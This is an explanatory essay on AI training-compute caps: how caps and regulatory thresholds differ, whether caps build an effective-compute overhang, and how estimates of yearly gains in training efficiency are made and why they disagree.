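# Whether algorithmic progress continues under training-compute caps

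## What would a training-compute cap limit, and what counts as algorithmic progress?

A training-compute cap limits the total amount of calculation that may go into training any one artificial intelligence (AI) model. People who worry about very capable AI have proposed such caps to slow its development, or to hold it at a chosen level while they work out the risks. Calculation is convenient to limit partly because it runs on specialised chips with few suppliers. One firm, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced logic in them, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). The amount that a training run uses can also be expressed as a single number. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) claims, among other advantages, that a developer can measure this amount early and an outsider can verify it.

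A cap limits how much calculation developers can use, but not how well they use it. Developers have kept finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If they continue to do so under a cap, models below it will keep improving, and when the cap is lifted, developers will be able to apply what they have learned to much larger runs immediately. But finding those savings, or benefiting much from them, may require large-scale computing, in which case a cap would also prevent much of the progress in efficiency. The dispute over caps is largely about which of these is closer to the truth. It is easily confused because "compute", "cap" and "algorithmic progress" each have more than one meaning.

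### How training uses compute

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text, and a program slightly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Post-training is all the training that follows. Developers may train the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to a good score. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, wrote that post-training generally used much less compute than pre-training, but warned that this might change as developers scaled up reinforcement learning.

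Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text needs roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Hardware speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a common reference chip in writing on AI governance, is rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, ten thousand H100s would take about 116 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. In practice the run would take longer, because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

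In *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?*, the AI safety course provider BlueDot explains that more training compute has brought more capability because models improve with more parameters and more training, both of which require compute. A larger model can represent more patterns, and more text gives it more evidence about which patterns are real. Researchers have found that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as compute grows, along curves regular enough to extrapolate, which they call scaling laws. These laws are empirical, and they fit prediction error more closely than any particular skill. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute as a yardstick for regulators, still call it an imperfect proxy for risk.

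### Four kinds of limit

The simplest limit is a cap on the compute used in a single training run. One draft treaty, Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model. Such a cap doesn't limit the number of runs. A developer who would have used 10^26 FLOP on one model could instead do a hundred runs at the limit and try a different idea in each.

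A cap also needs a rule for what compute counts toward a training run. This matters for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its larger "teacher", BERT, with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The counting rule in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) includes the teacher's training in a distilled model's total, so DistilBERT's total would be about 103% of BERT's.

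A per-actor FLOP budget covers everything an actor computes over some period. Barnett gives the example of 10^21 FLOP a month, which a government could enforce by rationing cloud computing or by requiring chips that count their own operations. Experiment compute (the compute researchers use to test ideas), failed runs, and the training of the final model all count toward the same budget.

A cap on hardware limits the chips an actor may own or use. In Barnett's example the ceiling is 5,000 trillion FLOP per second, or five H100s. Five H100s running at full capacity for a month perform about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, thirteen times the monthly budget in the previous example. A single run can be any size if the actor keeps it going long enough, though reaching 10^24 FLOP would take more than six years. Budgets and hardware caps are both total-compute caps because they restrict all of an actor's computing,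 whereas a single-run cap restricts only the largest runs.

Another kind of cap is a freeze on new data centres, such as New York's, which applies to no particular developer or model. Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, reports that the governor's order of 14 July 2026 halts projects that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air. The halt will last up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). By Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, the 50-megawatt threshold corresponds to a site with about 50,000 H100s.

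Existing data centres keep running under a freeze of this kind, and their owners can install faster chips. Developers can also move chips from one job to another. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives illustrative figures for a hypothetical company that uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. A company like that could enlarge its training runs for some time without new buildings.

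### Caps and reporting thresholds

Laws already contain thresholds in FLOP, but these do not cap training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that applies more regulatory scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity, such as training compute. A developer can still train a model above the threshold by accepting the extra duties. Koopmanschap and Barten make the same distinction in their survey of proposed treaties, where a "strict" threshold prohibits the activity above it and a "regulated" one requires licensing or monitoring.

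Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, report on it and monitor incidents. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of models above the same threshold to publish a safety framework. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends that lawmakers use a compute threshold as a filter for deciding which models to examine more closely, and that they keep a mechanism for updating it.

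The threshold and the cap have to move in opposite directions over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the 10^26 threshold should rise so that it continues to cover only a few frontier systems. A cap meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach would have to fall, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that the capability requires.

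No government appears to have a true training-compute cap in force as of early December 2026. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) tabulates the European, American and British regimes and finds that each triggers obligations but none forbids a training run because of its size. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September (Hsiao, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, 2026). Later that month, he and technology executives reached an accord that combined voluntary safety standards with support for more data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has called for laws to pace the frontier (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026), but these remain proposals. Anthropic itself has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones,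 which sets no limit on training FLOP (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

American export controls on chips come closest to a large-scale test of a training-compute cap. In November 2026, the government tightened them again by requiring licences for advanced chips bound for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies (Inquisitr, *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips*, 2026). Such controls restrict the supply of hardware to one country's firms, but they don't limit what a firm may do with the chips it has.

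### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Some of the best-known examples are changes to a model's architecture, the way it arranges its calculations. The LSTM, the standard language model of the mid-2010s, reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. The transformer, which replaced it, relates all the tokens in a passage to one another in parallel. A mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3, contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have many parameters without using all of them on every token.

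The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Take a new training method that reaches the old results with a third of the compute. Its gain is 3. A developer can use it to build the same model as before for a third of the FLOP, or keep the budget where it was and build a better model. Effective compute expresses the second option as a number:

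effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × training compute

With the new method, a run of 10^26 FLOP performs as well as a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have with the old method, so its effective compute is 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer has still used only 10^26 FLOP and would comply with a legal cap set at that level.

Progress under the cap is the rise in capability that developers can reach while staying below a fixed limit. Suppose the government then lifts the limit and the developer already has the chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP. Effective compute rises to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, thirty times what the old method gave at the old limit, with a factor of ten from hardware and a factor of three from the new method. The jump that becomes possible soon after a cap ends is called an effective-compute overhang.

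Algorithmic progress is harder to define than the formula implies. Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" because better training data may account for most of the measured gains, and the usual estimates compare finished models without separating the effects of data and algorithms. Most papers use the term "algorithmic progress" but still include data improvements. Including them is right when studying a cap, because a limit on FLOP does not stop a developer from cleaning up a dataset.

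Distillation fits the definition of algorithmic progress badly, because the student model needs little compute only if someone has already trained the teacher. Epoch AI observes that if the largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce that run's capabilities with less compute but can't produce higher capabilities at 10^25 FLOP. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the efficiency gain from distillation carries over to the largest runs.

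Some improvements matter under one kind of cap but hardly at all under another. A quarter of the 36 innovations that Barnett catalogued needed almost no FLOP to test, and several were faster ways of carrying out mathematically equivalent operations. One of these, FlashAttention, speeds up a central step of the transformer. It helps a lot under a hardware cap, because the same chips can do more training in a month, but very little under a cap on the number of operations, because the operations still have to be carried out.

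### Training efficiency and the price of running a model

Running a finished model, called inference, also uses compute, and its cost can fall for reasons unrelated to training efficiency. For example, a developer may train a small model on far more text than would be economical for training alone, which raises the cost of training but lowers the cost of each later answer. A drop in the price of using a model of a given quality is therefore weak evidence of the kind of algorithmic progress that matters for a training cap.

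However, inference can partly substitute for training. Reasoning models get more capability from the same training by working through a problem at length before they answer. Ansari suggests, using illustrative numbers, that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. If the real saving is close to that, a cap on training alone leaves a large loophole. Training and inference also overlap, because in reinforcement learning the model must run to produce the attempts it learns from. Dean and Larsen class those attempts as internal inference, and count inference that helps to train more capable models as capabilities work.

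### One gain or many

The step from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 assumed that the new method saves two-thirds of the compute whatever the size of the run. Improvements like that are called scale-invariant, and they shift the whole curve of capability against compute by the same factor. The gain from a scale-dependent improvement changes with the size of the run, and usually grows as runs get larger. Epoch AI's essay argues that much of the measured progress may not be scale-invariant.

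The difference matters considerably for a cap. Suppose a method multiplies effective compute by 3 at 10^26 FLOP but only by 1.5 at 10^24 FLOP. Developers capped at 10^24 FLOP would get an effective compute of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP from it, and might reasonably doubt that it was worth adopting. The full gain of 3 would still be available to whoever first trained at 10^26 FLOP.

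## Why might a cap build up an overhang, and why might it not?

Critics of training-compute caps often argue that caps build up an effective-compute overhang, so that progress is held back and then arrives all at once. They say this would be bad for safety because researchers would have little time to study models of intermediate strength.

The objection became prominent in 2023, after an open letter asked AI companies to pause their largest training projects for six months. Scott Alexander surveyed the ensuing debate on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Pause For Thought* (2023). As he summarises the objection, a pause might slow algorithmic progress "very slightly", because researchers would have fewer big models to test new algorithms on, but would not slow hardware progress at all. Six months of gradual improvement would then arrive in one jump.

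### The premises

The argument applies to a cap on training compute only if research continues while the cap holds. A cap on single training runs would still allow plenty of research. A hundred H100s running at full speed for a month perform about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so under a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run, a developer could do as many experiments of that size as it had chips for. Developers would also have money for this research, since existing models already earn revenue.

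An overhang also requires chips to keep accumulating. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, expected this to happen because graphics processors (GPUs), the usual chips for training, have so many other uses that governments would find it hard to stop their development. On Belrose's figures, the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every 2.5 years. It would therefore grow 16-fold in ten years but only about threefold in four, so a large build-up within a few years would require developers to buy many more chips as well as better ones.

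The overhang argument is stronger if a cap also shifts effort toward efficiency. Researchers who can't plan a bigger run might work harder on the run they are allowed. Zach Stein-Perlman doubts this in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), because people who are good at scaling up training may not be good at inventing algorithms, and a lab that could easily have made faster algorithmic progress would presumably have done so already. But a developer that expects ten times more compute next year has good reason to look for methods that use it rather than methods that save it, which weakens the second point. The overhang argument doesn't require a shift toward efficiency, only that research continues at roughly its old pace.

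Finally, the cap has to end, and fairly abruptly. As Stein-Perlman points out, if a cap is stable and nobody can evade it, it doesn't matter what developers could do without it. But a cap might expire on a set date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it in alarm at a rival country's progress. Belrose thought a careful phase-out unlikely, and said that even a gradual one would make hardware available faster than if there had been no pause. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a supporter of international limits agreed that stopping temporarily and then removing every limit would be risky, but objected that nobody was proposing it. That objection defends the proposals, but it offers less reassurance about what happens if a cap collapses against its designers' wishes.

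### Catching up or merely resuming

Stein-Perlman asks whether a lab that resumes larger runs after a cap suddenly ends would catch up with where it would have been, or only start growing again at its old rate. If labs return to an underlying curve of progress, a four-year halt has almost no lasting effect, but if they only resume their old rate of growth, they stay four years behind. Stein-Perlman thinks the answer is somewhere between the two but doesn't say where.

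One way to approach the question is to imagine a training run as large as GPT-4's in 2018, five years before OpenAI released that model. If the result would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute matters most, and a lab with enough chips can catch up quickly. If it would have been much worse, something that people learned in the meantime was essential. Under a cap, people could still learn some of those things, such as better architectures, but they could not practice running very large jobs. A run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a team that had completed one of 10^27 the year before, though Stein-Perlman does not know how much better.

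More capable models also bring in revenue, investment, talented staff and useful data, and they help with research. A lab held below a cap would lose some of these benefits, so it would be less likely to catch up fully.

### Progress under the cap and the jump after it

Better methods increase what developers can do while the cap holds, but accumulated hardware does not increase the size of the largest permitted training run until the cap ends, when it produces a jump.

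Suppose training runs are capped at 10^26 FLOP for four years, and that this is the largest run developers could manage when the cap begins. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues put growth in training efficiency at about 3× a year. At that rate, efficiency grows 81× (3^4) over the four years, and a run at the limit ends up with an effective compute of 8.1 × 10^27 FLOP. If the cap slows efficiency growth to 1.5× a year, the gain is only about 5×.

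If the cap then ends and usable hardware has also grown 3× a year, developers can do a run with 81 times as many FLOP, and effective compute rises by another factor of 81. The table gives the results for two rates of efficiency growth, and for a case in which hardware growth slows as well. Its figures are calculated assuming that every improvement is scale-invariant and that developers can use all their new hardware at once.

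| Efficiency growth per year | Hardware growth per year | Progress under the cap | Jump when the cap ends | Effective compute afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 81× | 81× | 6.6 × 10^29 FLOP |
| 1.5× | 3× | 5× | 81× | 4.1 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 1.5× | 1.5× | 5× | 5× | 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP |

The jump is the same size in the top two rows. On these assumptions, fast algorithmic progress weakens a cap while it holds and changes the level from which developers jump when it ends. It does not enlarge the jump, because developers have already been using the better methods.

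Without a cap, and with efficiency and hardware each growing 3× a year, effective compute would have grown 9× a year and reached 6.6 × 10^29 FLOP. Developers in the top row reach the same level, so they catch up completely. In the middle row they end up short by a factor of 16, or about fifteen months of growth at the uncapped rate, and in the bottom row by a factor of 256, or about two and a half years. A cap can therefore cause both a large jump and a lasting delay.

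People often multiply the gains from hardware and algorithms and call the product the overhang. A reader who replied to *Against argument from overhang risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that after three years of better chips the same money would buy 64 times as much compute, and that algorithms would improve at least as fast, for a combined factor of 4,096. But the reader had a single-run cap in mind, and under that kind of cap developers would already have been using most of the 64-fold algorithmic gain. The hardware figure also looks high, because it would require compute per dollar to quadruple every year, whereas three years at Belrose's rate would give a factor of about 2.3.

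Alexander separately discusses the gradual effect, which could make a permanent ban fail even without a jump. Suppose a government banned almost everyone from owning a computer more powerful than a laptop. If training methods kept improving, people could eventually, perhaps decades later, train a cutting-edge model on laptops.

### The case against a large overhang

The top row of the table assumes that research and chip production would continue as if there were no cap. Opponents of the overhang argument think both depend on the training runs that the cap restricts.

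Researchers must find out which of their many ideas work in large models, and small tests can mislead them. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, concluded from a literature review and some small experiments that the largest advances had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Scale-dependent improvements are also easier to notice in big experiments, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at 2026 scale, so researchers would need less skill to recognise its value. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and model algorithmic progress as a spillover from investment in compute. If they are right, the historical rate of efficiency growth is a poor guide to the rate once compute stops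 growing.

However, scale dependence can also enlarge an overhang. If researchers can't discover an improvement without a large run, a cap prevents the discovery and leaves no gain to release later. But they may discover it in a small run, where it helps only a little, and get the rest of the gain when they scale up. Forethought gives the hypothetical case of an algorithm with a compute-equivalent gain of 3 today and 100 at a larger scale. A developer who found it under a cap would get the factor of 3 immediately and a further factor of 33 after moving to the larger scale, on top of the gain from hardware. So scale dependence reduces progress under the cap, but it could make the later jump either larger or smaller.

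The hardware half of the argument can also be challenged. According to *Against argument from overhang risk*, a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything AI progress requires, including chips, research and new recruits. Much of the work also has to happen in sequence, so it might take developers almost as long after a pause as it would have without one. Commenters replied that Nvidia also sells graphics cards to gamers, and that demand for running existing models would keep rising.

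That reply is strong against a cap on individual runs, since developers can keep buying chips to serve customers and later use them for training. Dean and Larsen propose that their hypothetical company cut capabilities work from 64% of its compute to 19%, with most of the difference going to customers. The company could later more than triple its compute for capabilities work by moving the chips back, without buying any more. The reply is much weaker against a cap that also restricts how many chips a company may own or how many factories may make.

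There is little historical support for expecting a jump. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies* (2023) reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event halted a technology while its main input kept improving. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, but engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend.

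The post gives several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and money and talent move elsewhere while it lasts. A ban can also reduce demand for the input. Jet engines improved whether or not anyone was breaking records with them, because racing cars accounted for almost none of the demand. AI developers are among the main buyers of GPUs, so a cap could slow hardware progress. The evidence is thin, since few technologies have been stopped by law and then fully released, but it suggests that a hardware build-up under a cap should be argued for rather than assumed.

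### Slower progress, and the facts in dispute

A middle view is that efficiency would keep improving under a cap, but more slowly. In Josephson's version, hardware limits would make the largest advances harder to find and confirm, while smaller improvements that work at any scale would continue to accumulate. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* likewise suggests that slower growth in a lab's total compute could make new algorithmic improvements harder to find. This view roughly implies the middle row of the table if chip production continues, and the bottom row if chip production slows too.

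Slower discovery under a cap might create an overhang of improvements that researchers have yet to find. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats the stock of unused software efficiency as large and quick to use up, and argues that reducing one kind of overhang increases others. If the improvements researchers miss under a cap are easy to find once they have more compute, part of the lost progress will come back soon after the cap ends, but if each improvement depends on the one before it, most of the delay will last.

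The three views differ mainly on a few factual questions: how much training efficiency has really improved, how much of that improvement came from methods that would still work in smaller runs, and how large an experiment has to be to separate good ideas from bad ones. Tom Davidson, a researcher whose objection Josephson reports, argues that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer experiments are now close to the size of the largest runs. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. If experiments of that size are large enough to identify good ideas, a single-run cap of 10^26 FLOP would barely interfere with research, though a tight limit on total compute might stop much of it. It also matters whether AI systems that do research can make up for scarce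 experiment compute. The size of the jump also depends on whether companies would keep buying chips at close to the old rate if they could not use them for larger training runs.

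## How fast has training efficiency improved?

The previous section's calculations assumed that training efficiency grows 3× a year, or 1.5× if a cap slows research. Most estimates of the real rate are about 3× or higher, but the central estimates run from about 2.5× to 20×, and their uncertainty intervals stretch from almost no progress to 200× a year. Depending on where in that range the real rate falls, better methods would take anywhere from a few months to many years to offset a cap.

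### Two ways of measuring

The more direct method is to choose a capability level, such as a test score, and track the least training compute anyone has used to reach it. Suppose the first model to reach the score used 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and by 2025 another developer reached it with 10^24. The compute required has fallen tenfold in two years, or about 3.2× a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who has worked on several of the main estimates, calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. It assumes little about how compute turns into capability, but it needs several models with known training compute and nearly equal ability, released at different times.

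The other method is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once, using their compute, release date and performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this equation:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability a developer gains by adding only compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

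To use the equation over several years, they combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They needed a combined scale because most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, stop being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. They estimated an average k of 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in the compute used. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since exp(0.297 / 0.168) is about 6, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year.

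This result is sensitive to k because the calculation divides by it. The Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and the Llama 3.1 models gave 0.12. With the same yearly rise in b, those values imply 4.4× and 12× a year. When Ho and colleagues repeated the whole calculation for each family, the results were further apart, at 4× and 20×. A lower k means extra compute improves capability less, so software must account for more of the observed improvement.

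### The estimates so far

The early work was on image recognition. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year. In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for image recognition halved every nine months, a gain of 2.5× a year.

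The figure of 3× a year that appears in much writing on AI policy comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring performance by prediction error on text. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives their original result as a halving of the compute needed for a given level of performance every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise cites a 2024 study for a rate of roughly 2–6× a year. A recalculation with updated data, which Epoch AI lists, left the central estimate unchanged but widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64×.

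The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, and its data end before reasoning models appeared. Later estimates include some post-training. Whitfill and colleagues measured performance by "time horizon", a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In two model families whose algorithms stayed fixed, they found that ten times more training compute lengthened the horizon a little less than threefold. Horizons across the industry had grown faster than this relationship and the increase in compute would predict, and they attributed the rest of the growth to better algorithms. They estimated that training efficiency had improved by about 3.5× a year.

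Aaron Scher got a much higher figure in 2025 with the direct method. According to Epoch AI, Scher's median across capability levels was 16× a year, and Scher's best guess after considering other evidence was 20×. In February 2026 Ho reviewed all this work and gave a best guess of 10× a year for training as a whole, including post-training. Ho did not derive that number from a formula and indicated that it could easily change.

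In October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, averaged four existing rates and arrived at a lower figure, about 2.5× a year. Tadepalli wanted to estimate the efficiency of running models rather than training them, and so gave half the weight to a study of inference prices. The other three rates average about 2× a year. They include the 2022 and 2024 estimates above and a very low one, 1.09×, that counts only scale-invariant improvements. The average leaves out the faster results from Scher and from the *Rosetta Stone* paper. It is lower because it uses different inputs, so it is not evidence that progress has slowed.

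| Estimate | Measure of performance | Central rate per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Prediction error on text | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%), later 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 1.9–37× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 combined benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× across three model families |
| Scher | Benchmark scores | 16× (best guess 20×) | 2–200× (80%, for the best guess) |
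| Ho's best guess | Judgement from all of these | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| Tadepalli | Average of four rates, half from inference prices | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

One comparison somewhat supports the lower half of this range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. From this gap, Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency improved 2× to 5× a year.

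The upper half of the range is harder to reconcile with the visible changes developers have made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models have broadly similar designs, and suspects that better data and larger training runs account for much of the measured gain.

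### Why the estimates disagree

All of these estimates use few data points. The *Rosetta Stone* paper also tried the direct method, at ten overlapping capability levels with between 6 and 12 models in each. The compute requirement fell 2× a year at one level and 400× a year at another. One of Scher's levels gave 30,000×. A single pair of models can produce such extreme estimates. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to a factor of 244 million over a year. That rate reflects the unusually large amount of compute Grok 4 used for its ability, not algorithmic progress at that pace.

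Many developers also keep their training compute secret, so researchers have to leave those models out or rely on outside estimates. Errors in these estimates especially affect the direct method, because it keeps only the model that used the least compute at each date. If someone underestimates a model's compute by a factor of ten, that model may well determine the trend. Figures for post-training compute are even scarcer, and no published estimate fully captures progress in post-training, which has become a large part of how developers improve their models.

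Even with perfect data, it would be difficult to separate the contribution of software from that of compute, because newer models tend to have both better methods and more compute. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5× a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all their models together instead of within families, some of the benefit of better software was attributed to compute, and the rate of algorithmic progress came out at 2.7× a year (95% interval 1.1× to 6.5×). An ordinary regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20× a year (7× to 40×). The two intervals don't overlap, although both estimates come from the same collection of models.

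Benchmarks can exaggerate progress if developers train their models to do well on particular tests. To check for this, the same paper compares capability scores from benchmarks on which leading developers had reported results with scores from benchmarks they had ignored. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of what the best models gain in a year, but the difference was not statistically significant. So targeting probably explains only a small part of the measured progress. The comparison can't rule out that models have improved more at benchmark tasks in general than at the work people want from them.

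Distilled models are another source of error, because researchers usually count only the student's compute, not the teacher's. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models from their main analysis. Including them lowered the estimate only slightly, from about 6× to about 5× a year. This comparison is only a partial check, because developers often don't say which models they distilled, so some models in the main analysis may have learned from larger ones.

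### Differences between labs

Some of the statistical models assume that every lab has equally good software at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption could badly distort the 2024 estimate, and Ho concedes that the assumption is false.

Labs choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. Two labs might release equally capable models in the same year, one using excellent methods and little training data, the other compensating for poor methods with a lot of data. A researcher who can't see the difference in methods will mistakenly conclude that data hardly matters. The researcher will then attribute the improvement over the years to the passage of time, which the statistical model uses to measure algorithmic progress.

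Some evidence suggests this happened. The exponent that describes how fast prediction error falls with more data was about 0.37 in experiments that held the algorithms fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 paper. Because the estimated rate of progress has this exponent in the denominator, Whitfill calculates as a first pass that the paper may have overstated progress by a factor of about nine. The factor applies to the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, so a rate of 3× a year would become about 1.13× a year.

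The bias could also make the estimate too low. If the labs with the best methods also tend to have the most data, the statistical model overestimates the effect of data and underestimates algorithmic progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true growth rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when labs with better methods tended to have less data and 16.5% when they tended to have more. Whitfill also warns that the two exponents might differ for many reasons other than selection, and the 2024 paper attributes the gap to the size of the models in its dataset.

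Two later estimates partly avoid the problem by measuring the effect of compute within families of models that share their algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues published one of them three months after the note. The estimates are still 3.5× and 6× a year, so 1.13× looks too low. But each relies on only two or three model families, so the reduction in bias comes with a good deal of noise.

### Similar figures for different things

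Three well-known figures seem to be close. The 2024 paper estimates that the compute requirement halves about every eight months, Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4× a year, and a study of AI prices found about 3× a year. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the similarity is a coincidence, because each figure measures something different.

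The first is about the training compute needed for a given performance. Byrnes thinks much of the improvement comes from developers using old improvements at larger scale. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold between 2018 and 2025 just because training runs got bigger, the 2024 method would record a tenfold gain in algorithms even if nobody had invented anything in those years.

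Amodei's figure covers any change that gets more out of a training budget, including running a model more efficiently on the hardware. Suppose a company buys more chips and the connections between them become a bottleneck, so that the chips' achieved share of their rated speed drops from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. This looks like a 1.5× improvement in algorithms inside the company, but an outsider would see only more chips running as efficiently as before. Anyone who counts both the new chips and the engineers' 1.5× has counted part of the gain twice. Like FlashAttention, such gains do little for a developer under a cap on total FLOP.

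The third figure is for the cost of running trained models. Byrnes thinks it is roughly right and mostly reflects developers distilling better and better large models into small ones.

Byrnes guesses that since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and one correction to the balance between model size and data, improvements to the core learning algorithm have saved less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. This excludes better data. Byrnes admits to having no experience of training language models, and the guess conflicts with a claim by a man who runs a company that trains them. But the argument about definitions doesn't depend on the guess, and it means that the three figures can't be used to confirm one another.

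Byrnes also tries the guess out on nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train seven years earlier, so the price has fallen roughly 600-fold. Byrnes suggests this might break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from using the hardware better, 5× from better learning algorithms and 8× from better data. On that breakdown, only the last two would help under a cap on FLOP. Together they make 40×, or about 1.7× a year, the same rate Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition.

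### Falling prices

The price of using a model of a given ability can fall much faster than the rates estimated for training. Tadepalli cites 2025 work by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, in which the price of a fixed level of performance fell 9× to 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Prices fall when chips get cheaper, providers cut their margins, or developers make smaller models that perform as well as older large ones.

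In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate some of these causes by looking at open-weight models, which any company can download and host, so competition should keep prices close to costs. As Tadepalli reports their results, hardware accounted for about 1.3× a year. That left about 3× a year for algorithms, or 3.2× on a test of graduate-level science questions, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×. Prices can fall at very different rates even within one subject. *The Price of Progress* cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5× a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2× on another.

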